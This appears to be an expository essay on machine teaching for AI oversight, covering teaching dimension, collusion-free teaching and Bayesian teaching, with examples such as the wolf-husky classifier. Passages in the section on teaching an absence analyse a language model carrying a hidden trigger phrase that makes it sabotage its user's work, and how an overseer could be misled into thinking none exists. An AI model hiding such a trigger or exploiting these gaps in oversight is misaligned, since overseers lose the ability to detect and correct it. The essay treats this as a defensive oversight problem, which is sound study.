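# Teaching a Model's Internal Concepts to Human Overseers with Chosen Examples

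## What it means to teach a model's concept by example

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples so that a learner arrives at a particular concept. Computer scientists developed much of its theory for algorithms as learners, and psychologists and education researchers have applied it to people. It is also relevant to overseeing AI. A trained AI system sorts cases by rules that emerged from its training data and exist only as a large set of numbers. An overseer, a person who must judge whether the system's behaviour is acceptable, has to work out what those rules are. The obvious way is to look at what the system did in some cases, but how well this works depends a lot on which cases the overseer sees.

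A small experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. From these examples, the classifier learned a rule about snow. On sixty further photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the decisions were correct, but in the other two the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky".

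At first, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might use, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work well in the real world. When the students saw the same photographs again with the image regions behind each decision marked, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted the classifier. No comparison group looked twice without the markings, so part of the change may come from the second look, but surely not most of it.

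If the only candidate rules are "it is a wolf" and "there is snow", the eight correct decisions among the ten bare ones fit both rules equally well, and only the two mistakes help in choosing between them. But if a classifier errs on one photograph in twenty, a random sample of ten decisions contains no mistakes about 60 percent of the time.

A *concept* is a rule that determines whether, or to what degree, each possible case belongs. "Contains snow" is a concept over photographs, and so is whatever the classifier computes, even if that has no short name. The *teacher* is the person or procedure that picks the examples, the *learner* draws a conclusion from them, and the *target* is the concept the teacher wants the learner to acquire. An *exemplar* is an example the teacher chose in order to teach, rather than one that turned up at random. In oversight, the learner is a person and the teacher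 is often software that picks which cases to show.

The *concept class is* the set of all concepts the learner can consider. Suppose the world held only sixty photographs. There are 2⁶⁰ ways to divide them into "wolf" and "husky". Ten labelled photographs cut this to 2⁵⁰, and for each of the other fifty photographs, exactly half of the remaining concepts give "wolf". A learner who considered them all equally likely would know nothing about the unlabelled photographs. People do generalise from ten photographs, because they only consider a few kinds of rule, such as those based on species, coat colour, pose or background. However, if the target is not among the rules they consider, no choice of examples will teach it. A teacher therefore needs a *learner model*, a set of assumptions about how the learner draws conclusions from examples, which includes a guess at the concept class.

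### Three different targets

Teaching "what the model knows" can mean different things. The target may be a true category in the world, such as wolves, or the model's behaviour, such as when the classifier will output "wolf". It may also be an *internal concept*, which the model represents in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), whether or not people have a word for it. In that case, the learner has to work out what activates a certain neuron or a certain direction in the space of activations.

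In the husky experiment, a student who knew dogs perfectly and assumed that the classifier did too would have predicted eight of the ten decisions correctly without learning anything about the classifier. The two misses would have been the classifier's mistakes, which are the cases an overseer most needs to get right. Researchers call people's accuracy in predicting a system's actual output *fidelity*. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that fidelity is higher where the system is right than where it is wrong, because people project their own beliefs onto the system.

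The difference between the targets is clearer in a study of eye photographs. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a picture of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained such a network and used visualisations of its workings to propose 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They confirmed five by measuring new images, including that male eyes have more branches in their blood vessels. They then gave 26 ophthalmologists a lesson of about fifteen minutes, with a short presentation of the differences followed by fifty practice pairs with feedback. When asked to pick the male eye out of a pair, the doctors scored 51.6 percent before the lesson, no better than chance, and 65.9 percent after it.

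The right answer on that test was the patient's sex, so the doctors learned something about a true category. The experiment did not test whether they also learned the network's behaviour. The team notes that people ended up about as accurate as the network and calls this consistent with the idea that they had adopted all the knowledge drawn from it. But people can match the network's accuracy while giving different answers. Two judges who each get 66 percent of pairs right may agree on as few as 32 percent of them, and if their errors are independent they agree on about 55 percent. A direct test would ask the doctors to predict the network's answers, especially its wrong ones.

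The five confirmed differences are facts about eyes. The measurements do not establish that the network uses any of them, let alone what its internal concept is. The team treats the visualisations as inspiration for hypotheses, not as an account of how the network decides. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on patients with diabetic eye disease, adds that heat maps of a network's attention show which regions matter to a decision but not which features in those regions matter. Even knowing an internal concept does not guarantee knowing how the network will behave, because someone who knows precisely what one neuron responds to still has to find out what the rest of the network does with the signal.

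### Teaching as learning in reverse

Ordinary machine learning starts from data and looks for a model that fits. Machine teaching starts from the model and looks for the data. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write this as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta)+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta=\text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

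Here $D$ is the set of examples and $\hat\theta$ is the concept the learner infers from them. The teaching risk measures how far $\hat\theta$ is from the target concept. The teaching cost is, at its simplest, the number of examples, but it can also reflect the effort each one takes a human student. The weight $\eta$ sets how much risk the teacher will accept to reduce the teaching cost. The constraint on the right is the learner model, which specifies what this learner will conclude from any given set of examples and is a psychological hypothesis when the learner is a person.

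The same problem has two other forms. The teacher can fix an acceptable risk and look for the examples that achieve it with the least effort, or fix a limit on effort, such as an overseer's one free hour, and minimize the risk within it. If the teacher requires zero risk and measures effort by the number of examples, the solution is the smallest *teaching set*, a set of labelled examples that rules out every concept the learner could hold except the target. The theory's main measure of difficulty, the teaching dimension, is based on the size of such sets.

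A true category, a model's behaviour and an internal concept all fit this scheme, and only the risk term differs. It counts disagreements with the truth, the model's outputs or a neuron's response, respectively. The teacher does not have to write the target down. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher can know everything about how a target behaves and still have no compact statement of it. This is usually the case with a neural network, which will label any photograph although no one can state its rule.

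Most of the trouble comes from the learner model, as an example from the overview makes clear. A learner has to find the slope of a straight line through the origin. The target slope is 1, the learner sees a single point $(x,y)$, and it shrinks its estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}$$

The point (1, 1) lies on the target line. A learner with $\lambda=0$ infers the correct slope of 1 from it, but a learner with $\lambda=1$ infers a slope of one half. A teacher who knows about the shrinkage can compensate by giving the second learner the point (1, 2), which is off the line, and that learner then infers a slope of 1. The same point would lead a learner with $\lambda=2$ to a slope of two thirds and a learner with $\lambda=0$ to a slope of 2.

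Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must use the label that the target assigns, from a lying teacher, who may use any label. The point (1, 2) is a lie in this sense. The true point (10, 10) brings the learner with $\lambda=1$ to 100/101, so an extreme but genuine example can teach nearly as well as a false label. In oversight, an honest teacher shows only decisions the system really made.

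A teacher who already has the target concept still needs examples if the learner cannot take in the concept directly. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She cannot transfer the boundaries between them straight into a student's mind, so she picks informative rocks to show the student. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), which applies the same two-level optimisation to people who train robots, explicitly assumes that the learner can only learn from demonstrations because nobody can hand it the target parameters. A neural network's parameters can be handed to a human overseer, but having them does not help the overseer understand the concept.

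In all of this, the teacher selects the examples. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) distinguishes such teaching from *active learning*, in which the learner selects which cases to ask about. "Machine teaching" is also the name of a different field, which Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) define in *Machine Teaching* as research that makes people more productive at building machine learning models.

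### Examples or words

An overseer could also ask for a description of the concept. A description is quicker to read than a page of examples, and an accurate one states in a sentence what examples can only suggest. But there may be no word for the concept. Suppose a researcher finds an internal feature that seems to track whether a text is positive or negative, and labels it "sentiment". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that the feature probably differs systematically from human sentiment, and that the familiar label hides this.

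Models can also describe concepts themselves, sometimes in odd ways. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma, a small language model from Google, and trained only that word's internal representation, so that asking for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" means brevity to these models, but a person who read it as a definition would get the wrong idea. Across seven concepts, longer descriptions moved Gemma's behaviour 83 percent of the way to the target on average, compared with 25 percent for the first synonym it offered.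 But this test measures whether a description works on a model, and the same description may not work on a human reader.

A more ambitious method translates activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped the team trace some unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data. But the descriptions can also contain verifiably false claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute this problem to the training objective, because a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining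 what the activation does.

A test on the Alignment Forum, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, supports them, at least for a small model. The experimenters started one such system with deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, it recovered 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Explanations in words can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a sensible test, whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a related question, and concludes that it does.

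An example records an input the system received and the output it produced, and anyone with access can run it again. But true examples can still leave the concept unclear. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two sets of examples of the concept "even number": 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. A random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either set, but a naive learner who saw the first would probably take the concept to be "the number 2". The second set is better, but it also fits the concept "doubles of odd numbers", which adding 4 would rule out.

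Few people would think of "twice an odd number", so the omission does no harm with a human class. But an AI system's concept may well be a rule of that sort, one that fits every example shown but that no overseer would think of. Examples also leave open which feature of a case mattered (snow, or just a pale patch at the bottom of the picture), how far the concept extends beyond the cases shown, and why the teacher chose those cases.

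Several kinds of evidence bear on how much this matters in practice. Theorems give the number of examples that suffice for a learner with an assumed concept class and way of reasoning. Psychologists study whether people resemble that learner by comparing models of inference with the conclusions people draw. Controlled experiments can establish that one selection or order of examples causes people to learn more than another. When participants have to predict an AI system's decisions, the results bear directly on their understanding of its behaviour. A trial with chess grandmasters tests whether experts can learn a concept that previously only a machine had. For internal concepts, researchers have audited interpretations of neurons based on the inputs that activate them most. These audits are better at exposing a wrong interpretation than at confirming a right one. Research on selected evidence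 examines cases in which every example is true but the learner still infers the wrong concept.

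## How few examples suffice in theory

Suppose 1,023 loan applicants are ranked from lowest to highest income, and a system approves everyone at or above some cut-off. The cut-off can lie in 1,024 places, including the two extremes where the system approves everyone or no one. If the system rejects applicant 400 and approves applicant 401, a teacher can show those two decisions, and a learner who assumes there is a single cut-off will know where it is. One decision is enough if the system approves everyone or no one.

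A learner who has no teacher but can ask about any applicant needs 10 questions. The best first question is about applicant 512, because either answer leaves 512 possible cut-offs. Each further question halves that number.

A learner needs far more examples when they are drawn at random. Suppose the learner treats the lowest-income approved applicant seen so far as the cut-off. The learner is then wrong about everyone between the true cut-off and that applicant, so the error exceeds 1 percent only if every draw has missed the 1 percent of applicants just above the true cut-off. With $n$ draws, the probability of that is approximately $0.99^n$ (1 percent of 1,023 is not a whole number), which first falls below 5 percent at $n=299$. To be certain of the exact cut-off, the learner must see both applicants 400 and 401, which takes about 1,535 draws on average.

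*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the general pattern for thresholds like this one. The learner's error shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ random examples and as $1/2^n$ if the learner asks $n$ well-chosen questions, while a teacher needs two examples. With a million applicants, the learner would need to ask 20 questions, but a teacher would still need only two examples.

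### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Shinohara and Miyano, in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived independently at the basic definitions. Some concepts have smaller teaching sets than others, because fewer examples are enough to rule out all the alternatives. The *teaching dimension* of a concept class $\mathcal C$ is the number of examples that its hardest concept needs, when the teacher uses the smallest teaching set for each concept:

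$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal C)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \min_{S\in\mathcal T(c)}|S|$$

Here $\mathcal T(c)$ is the collection of all teaching sets for the concept $c$, and $|S|$ is the number of examples in $S$. The class of cut-offs has teaching dimension 2. The learner may choose among concepts in any way, as long as the chosen concept fits the examples. The teacher only has to know the concept class.

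Some enormous classes of rules can be taught with few examples. Suppose each applicant's file has 100 yes-or-no entries, and the system approves those who meet every condition in a certain set, such as being employed, having no past default and living locally. A rule can require each entry to be "yes", require it to be "no" or ignore it, so there are $3^{100}$ such rules, about $5\times10^{47}$. Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching a rule with $r$ conditions takes $r+2$ examples, or $r+1$ if every entry matters, so five are enough for the three-condition rule here.

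The teacher first presents two approved applicants who both meet the three conditions but differ in all 97 other entries, so none of those 97 can matter. The teacher then presents three rejected applicants, each identical to the first approved one except for failing a different condition. Each rejected applicant forms a *contrastive pair* with the first approved one, meaning two cases that differ only in what makes one belong to the concept and the other not. Each pair shows that one condition is necessary.

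The proof for ranges is similar. If the system approves applicants whose values on $d$ numerical scales all lie within certain limits, the teacher needs $2+2d$ examples. Two are approved applicants at opposite corners of the box formed by those limits, and the other $2d$ are rejected applicants, one just outside each face of the box.

These constructions use the structure of the class. For an arbitrary list of concepts, Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is the same problem as *set cover*. Each example eliminates some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. No efficient exact method is known, but a greedy method that always adds the example eliminating the most remaining wrong concepts finds a teaching set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. So computation is usually not the main obstacle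 if someone can write down the list of concepts.

### The cost of teaching an absence

The teaching dimension can also be very large for a class that looks simple. Suppose an overseer knows that a language model has at most one hidden trigger phrase, out of 1,000 candidates, that makes it misbehave. The possible concepts are the 1,000 single phrases and the empty set. If there is a trigger, one example of the model misbehaving identifies it. If there is none, the teacher has to show the model behaving well on all 1,000 phrases, because after any 999 of them, the remaining phrase could still be a trigger.

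With $n$ phrases, the class has $n+1$ concepts and teaching dimension $n$. This is the highest possible for a class of that size, because each example can be chosen to eliminate at least one wrong concept. The difficulty comes entirely from the empty set. Goldman and Kearns prove that any class reaching this maximum has one concept whose removal lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

*Recursive teaching* takes advantage of this. The teacher first finds the concepts that need the fewest examples and sets them aside with their teaching sets. The teacher then repeats the step on the concepts that remain, whose teaching sets now only have to distinguish them from each other. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the largest number of examples that any round requires. Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, also gives an equivalent formula:

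$$\mathrm{RTD}(\mathcal C)=\max_{\mathcal C'\subseteq\mathcal C}\ \min_{c\in\mathcal C'}\mathrm{TD}(c,\mathcal C')$$

Here $\mathrm{TD}(c,\mathcal C')$ is the size of the smallest teaching set for $c$ when the learner considers only the concepts in $\mathcal C'$. In the trigger class, the first round removes the 1,000 single-phrase concepts, each of which needs one example. Only the empty set remains, and it needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1. A learner who knows the procedure and sees one harmless phrase can infer that there is no trigger, because the teacher would have shown a trigger if there were one.

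Using one example instead of 1,000 reduces the evidence as well as the effort. A thousand correct labels rule out a trigger no matter who chose the phrases. One harmless phrase rules it out only if the teacher knows of any trigger there is and would reveal it. If the teacher is software that has missed the trigger, the overseer sees the same harmless phrase and wrongly concludes that there is no trigger.

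A teacher can also use fewer examples if an approximate answer is acceptable. Goldman and Kearns suggest a variant in which the teacher only has to rule out concepts that are not close to the target. On 1,000 equally common phrases, the empty set differs from each single-phrase concept in 0.1 percent of cases, so with a tolerance of 1 percent the teacher needs no examples. That tolerance would be reasonable for a photo classifier but far too loose for a trigger that makes a model sabotage its user's work.

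*Preference-based teaching* describes the same reduction in examples from the learner's side. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) defines it as teaching in which the teacher and the learner both know an order of preference over the concepts, and the learner picks the most preferred one that fits the examples. In the trigger class, the learner most prefers the empty set, so it picks that set until an example contradicts it. For any finite class, the best order of preference requires the same number of examples as recursive teaching.

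The number of examples needed to teach the cut-off class also drops to one. The learner who took the lowest approved applicant as the cut-off in effect preferred the highest cut-off that fits the examples. That learner needed about 299 random decisions to come close, but a teacher who knows the preference needs to show only the approval of applicant 401.

A learner's preference can also make a particular concept harder to teach. A learner who prefers "even number" to "twice an odd number" will infer "even number" from 2, 18 and 202. If the target is "twice an odd number", more positive examples won't help, because they are all even. The teacher has to include a negative example, such as 4. A teacher who is wrong about the learner's preferences would see no reason to do so.

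### Collusion

If the learner may draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, the two can cheat. They could number all the concepts and cases in advance and agree that case 17 stands for concept 17. A single example would then identify the concept, regardless of the example's content or label. Theorists call this *collusion* and must exclude it, because otherwise the number of examples needed would not measure anything about the concepts.

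The original teaching dimension rules out collusion by requiring the examples to work for every learner who respects the labels. For more permissive kinds of teaching, most theorists use a rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) states the rule as requiring that the labels be correct for the target, and that a learner who infers the target from its teaching set still infer it after seeing any additional correctly labeled examples.

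For example, suppose two photographs each show a wolf on snow, and the teacher and learner agree that photograph 1 stands for the concept "contains snow" and photograph 2 for "wolf". Both photographs belong to both concepts, so the labels are correct whichever concept is the target. If the target is "contains snow" and the learner sees both photographs, photograph 2 is an additional correct example, so the rule requires the learner to stay with "contains snow". By the same reasoning, the learner must stay with "wolf" if the target is "wolf". The learner sees the same examples in both cases and can't give two different answers, so this code breaks the rule.

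Two concepts *clash* in this way if each of them fits the other's teaching set. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call teaching without any such pair *no-clash teaching*. Write $T(c)$ for the cases the teacher shows, with their correct labels, when the target is $c$, and $c\,\triangle\,c'$ for the cases on which $c$ and $c'$ disagree. The condition is that for every two different concepts in the class,

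$$\bigl(T(c)\cup T(c')\bigr)\cap(c\,\triangle\,c')\neq\varnothing$$

At least one of the two teaching sets must contain a case that fits one concept but not the other. To repair the code above, the teacher could use a wolf on grass for "wolf" and keep the wolf on snow for "contains snow".

Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a teacher can satisfy the Goldman–Mathias rule exactly when there are no clashes. The photographs illustrate why a clash makes this impossible. When there are no clashes, a learner can look for a concept that fits every example shown and whose whole teaching set is among them. At most one concept meets both conditions, so extra examples cannot change the answer. The *no-clash teaching dimension* is the smallest number of examples that suffices for every concept without a clash, so it is the lowest number that any method can achieve under the rule.

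But the rule still permits some arrangements that look a lot like codes. Recall the learner who considers all $2^{60}$ ways of labelling sixty photographs. Under the original definition, the teacher has to show all sixty. No-clash teaching needs only thirty. The teacher divides the photographs into pairs and shows one from each pair. For a pair A and B, the teacher shows:

- A, labelled "husky", if both are huskies
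- B, labelled "husky", if only A is a wolf
- B, labelled "wolf", if only B is a wolf
- A, labelled "wolf", if both are wolves.

The learner infers the hidden photograph's label from the teacher's decision to hide it. This inference depends on knowing the teacher's scheme, not on anything about wolves or huskies. If the teacher swapped the roles of A and B, "A is a husky" would mean that B is a wolf. Fallat and colleagues make this objection to the Goldman–Mathias rule. The learner must first find out which of several possible teachers chose the examples, and settling that in advance is arguably collusion too. They propose a stricter rule that excludes rival teachers who use the same teaching sets to mean different things. If the stricter rule must hold for a finite class and every subset of it, the lowest achievable number of examples is the recursive teaching dimension.

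Simon uses a tournament to show how much the difference can matter. Everyone plays everyone else once, with no draws, and each player's concept consists of that player and everyone they beat. The teacher conveys a player's concept by showing that player as a member. No two concepts clash, because two players cannot both have beaten each other, so one example per concept is enough however many players there are. But a learner told only that Anna belongs would also have to consider the concepts of everyone who beat Anna. For tournaments with random results, the recursive teaching dimension typically grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of players.

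This matters in practice when the learner is a person. An overseer has not agreed on a scheme with the software that picks the examples, and may read too much or too little into its choices. A code also cannot teach an unfamiliar internal concept, because it can only point to an entry on a list that both sides already have. For oversight, the original teaching dimension seems the safest of these measures, and the recursive one seems reasonable to hope for. I would not rely on a no-clash figure unless someone had told the overseer how the teacher chooses examples.

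### Teaching compared with learning from random examples

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the corresponding measure for random examples. It is the size of the largest set of cases that a concept class can label in every possible way. The cut-off class has VC dimension 1 because a cut-off can approve or reject any one applicant, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. The trigger class also has VC dimension 1, since none of its concepts contains two phrases.

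At a fixed level of confidence, the number of random examples a good learner needs is proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. For the cut-offs at 1 percent error, $d/\varepsilon$ is 100, and requiring 95 percent confidence multiplies that by about three, which matches the 299 above. The size of a teaching set doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, because a teaching set leaves no error.

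Goldman and Kearns show that the original teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. It is far above for the trigger class. To show that it can be far below, they build a class that could have, for example, 1,024 concepts. Each concept has one case that belongs to it alone, and the labels of ten other cases give the concept's number in binary. Across the concepts, those ten cases take every possible combination of labels, so the VC dimension is 10, but a teacher can identify any concept by showing the one case that only it contains.

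Theorists have therefore asked whether some fairer measure of teaching always stays close to the VC dimension. If so, a class simple enough to learn from random examples would also be quick to teach exactly. Recursive teaching needs at most $\log_2|\mathcal C|$ examples, where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of concepts. To see why, suppose we repeatedly pick a case on which the remaining concepts disagree and give it the label that fewer of them assign. Each step eliminates at least half of them, so after at most $\log_2|\mathcal C|$ examples one concept is left, and those examples are a teaching set for it. The same argument applies to the concepts that remain in each later round.

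This limit grows with the size of the class. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) replaced it with one that, for a given VC dimension $d$, grows only as $\log\log|\mathcal C|$. Chen, Cheng and Tang then proved a limit that does not depend on the size of the class but is exponential in $d$. Hu, Wu and colleagues reduced this to a multiple of $d^2$ in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017). The constants are large, so for $d=2$ their theorem guarantees only that about 150 examples are enough. Nobody has proved a limit proportional to $d$, or found a class that rules one out.

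The recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension, though. The smallest example, found by Manfred Warmuth, is a class of ten concepts over five cases, with a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues print the whole class, so readers can easily check that any two labelled examples fit two or three of the ten concepts and therefore never single one out. The class's no-clash dimension is only 2. The table compares the four measures on the classes discussed here.

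| Concept class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive | No-clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on 1,023 applicants | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One trigger among $n$ phrases, or none | 1 | $n$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 concepts, each with a case of its own and a binary number | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every labelling of 60 photographs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Warmuth's class | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension, and whether one exists is still open. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) announces a proof that none exists, but the proof contains an error. It uses a procedure that repeatedly removes concepts that $d$ examples single out, and its second lemma asserts that at least one such concept always remains. Warmuth's class, where $d=2$, has no such concept even at the start. The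 procedure is also a form of recursive teaching, so if the lemma were true, the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension. The theorem may still be true. A later paper, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026), describes the general question as open. It proves that the no-clash dimension is at most the VC dimension for one family of classes, in which each concept consists of a point in a planar network and its immediate neighbours.

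In *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues obtain a limit equal to the VC dimension for a different model of teaching. This result does not settle the question. It would if their model always obeyed the Goldman–Mathias rule, because the no-clash dimension would then have to be at least as low.

All of these measures let the teacher use any case in the domain, but an overseer's software may have to choose from a log of past decisions. The closest theory is *sample compression*, in which one party keeps a few examples from a given sample and another recovers the labels of the whole sample from them. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that about $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, plus a short string of extra bits, suffice however long the log is. The best previous limit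 was exponential in $d$. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously.

This is a major result in learning theory, but it doesn't show how to explain a model to people. The recovered rule only has to agree with the log, so it may differ from the system's rule everywhere else. The second party also has to replay an algorithm and take a weighted vote over a large collection of concepts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that for some classes the smallest compressed sets require collusion.

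### What the theorems assume

The teacher has to know which concepts the learner is considering. If the learner in the loan example also thinks the system might reject people with very high incomes, the rejection of applicant 400 and the approval of applicant 401 leave 623 possible upper limits. Just one more example, the approval of applicant 1,023, would rule out all but the correct one. But a teacher who believes the learner only considers single cut-offs has no reason to include it.

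Sometimes a few examples cannot supply the missing knowledge. Suppose a content filter blocks a message if it contains both violence and instructions, or both a weapon and a price. Goldman and Kearns's method teaches this rule with six examples. For each combination, the teacher shows one blocked message with only those two features, and two allowed messages that each lack one of them. But the learner has to know beforehand that there are at most two combinations. Goldman and Kearns stress that a teacher can force the learner to add a combination but cannot enforce an upper limit on the number of combinations. A rule with a third combination that appears in none of the six messages would also fit all of them. Overseers rarely know how many separate exceptions a trained system has learned.

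The theorems also assume that the learner discards every concept that conflicts with an example and never makes a mistake. A small teaching set has no spare examples to make up for a mistake. If the learner forgets that applicant 400 was rejected, 401 cut-offs remain possible. If the learner instead forgets that applicant 401 was approved, 624 remain possible. Forgetting one of 299 random decisions would usually make little difference. Bayesian models of learning relax the first assumption by letting an example lower a concept's probability without necessarily eliminating it.

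Finally, the target must be one of the concepts the learner is considering, which is the hardest assumption to defend for a neural network. Suppose the system approves everyone from applicant 401 upwards except applicants 700 to 710, because of some quirk in its training data. After seeing applicants 400 and 401, a learner who only considers single cut-offs will confidently infer a cut-off at 401, which is right for 1,012 of the 1,023 applicants. Showing the learner that applicant 705 was rejected reveals that something is wrong, but it does not teach the exception. No single cut-off fits all three decisions, so this learner has no concepts left, and the theory does not specify what the learner should conclude.

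## Models of the human learner, and what happens when they are wrong

A person who believes in a single cut-off and then sees that the system rejected applicant 705 may treat the rejection as a one-off error and still believe in the cut-off, though a little less firmly. Bayesian models describe such a learner. The learner gives every concept a probability, called the *prior* before any examples and the *posterior* after them. Bayes' rule multiplies each concept's prior by its *likelihood*, which is how probable the examples would be if that concept were correct, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

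A learner shown the numbers 2, 18 and 202, as in the earlier example, might start out thinking "even number" 100 times as probable as "twice an odd number", and believe that someone drew the three numbers at random from the concept's members between 1 and 1,000. That range contains 500 even numbers but only 250 that are twice an odd number, so each draw is twice as probable under the narrower concept. Three draws would raise the narrower concept's probability from 1 percent to about 7 percent, and ten draws that all fit it would raise it to 91 percent.

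This depends on where the learner thinks the numbers came from. If someone drew them from the whole range and then labelled them, the three numbers are equally probable under both concepts, and the learner should not change their opinion of either. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) calls drawing from within the concept *strong sampling* and drawing from the whole range *weak sampling*. Neither describes a teacher, who picks examples on purpose.

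### Bayesian teaching

In *Bayesian teaching*, the teacher works out what the learner would believe after each possible set of examples, and favours the sets that leave the learner most confident in the target. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, give a rule that amounts to this:

$$p_T(x\mid t)=\frac{p_L(t\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p_L(t\mid x')}\ \propto\ \frac{p_L(x\mid t)}{p_L(x)}$$

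Here $x$ is a set of labelled examples, $t$ is the target concept, and $p_T(x\mid t)$ is the probability that the teacher shows $x$. The learner's posterior for the target is $p_L(t\mid x)$, and the sum runs over every set the teacher could show. On the right, $p_L(x\mid t)$ is the likelihood of $x$ under the target, and $p_L(x)$ is its average likelihood over all concepts, weighted by the learner's prior. Good teaching examples are therefore much more probable under the target than under its rivals.

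A small case in the appendix to Shafto and colleagues' paper can be restated with loans. Suppose a system sorts applicants into low, middle and high incomes and approves one unbroken range. It could follow six rules: approve a single group (three rules), low and middle, middle and high, or everyone. The learner considers all six equally likely, and the teacher can show the decisions for two of the three groups. If the system approves everyone, the teacher can show approvals for low and middle, low and high, or middle and high incomes.

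| Decisions shown | Rules that fit | Learner's posterior for "everyone" | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high approved | Everyone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Low and middle approved | Low and middle; everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Middle and high approved | Middle and high; everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first pair leaves the learner certain because the range has no gaps. The teacher shows each pair with probability equal to its posterior divided by the sum of the posteriors, which is 2, so it still shows one of the weaker pairs half the time. Shafto and colleagues raise the posterior to a power $\alpha$ to control how strongly the teacher favors the better pairs. At $\alpha=0$ the teacher picks at random among the pairs that fit, and at very large $\alpha$ it always picks the best pair. They set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout, and argue that favoring the best pair less strongly works better when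 the teacher has misjudged the learner.

The best examples for teaching are often not the most typical ones. Eaves and Shafto applied Bayesian teaching to a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. They fitted a model with 16 topics to the plot summaries of 1,000 films and looked for the single summary that would best teach the topic of war. The method selected *Apocalypse Now*. The two summaries with the highest likelihood were of dramas unrelated to war.

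In a simulation with three topics, a learning algorithm made smaller errors with documents chosen this way than with random ones. The advantage was largest with one document and had mostly disappeared by the fourth, when random documents were likely to have covered all three topics. The learner was the same kind of algorithm that the teacher assumed, so the result is only weak evidence about how people learn. Researchers have since used Bayesian teaching to explain an image classifier to human participants.

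### Learners who reason about the teacher

A learner who knows that the examples come from a helpful teacher can draw stronger conclusions. In Shafto and colleagues' cooperative model, each side's reasoning includes the other's:

$$p_T(x\mid t)\propto p_L(t\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad p_L(t\mid x)=\frac{p_T(x\mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_c p_T(x\mid c)\,p(c)}$$

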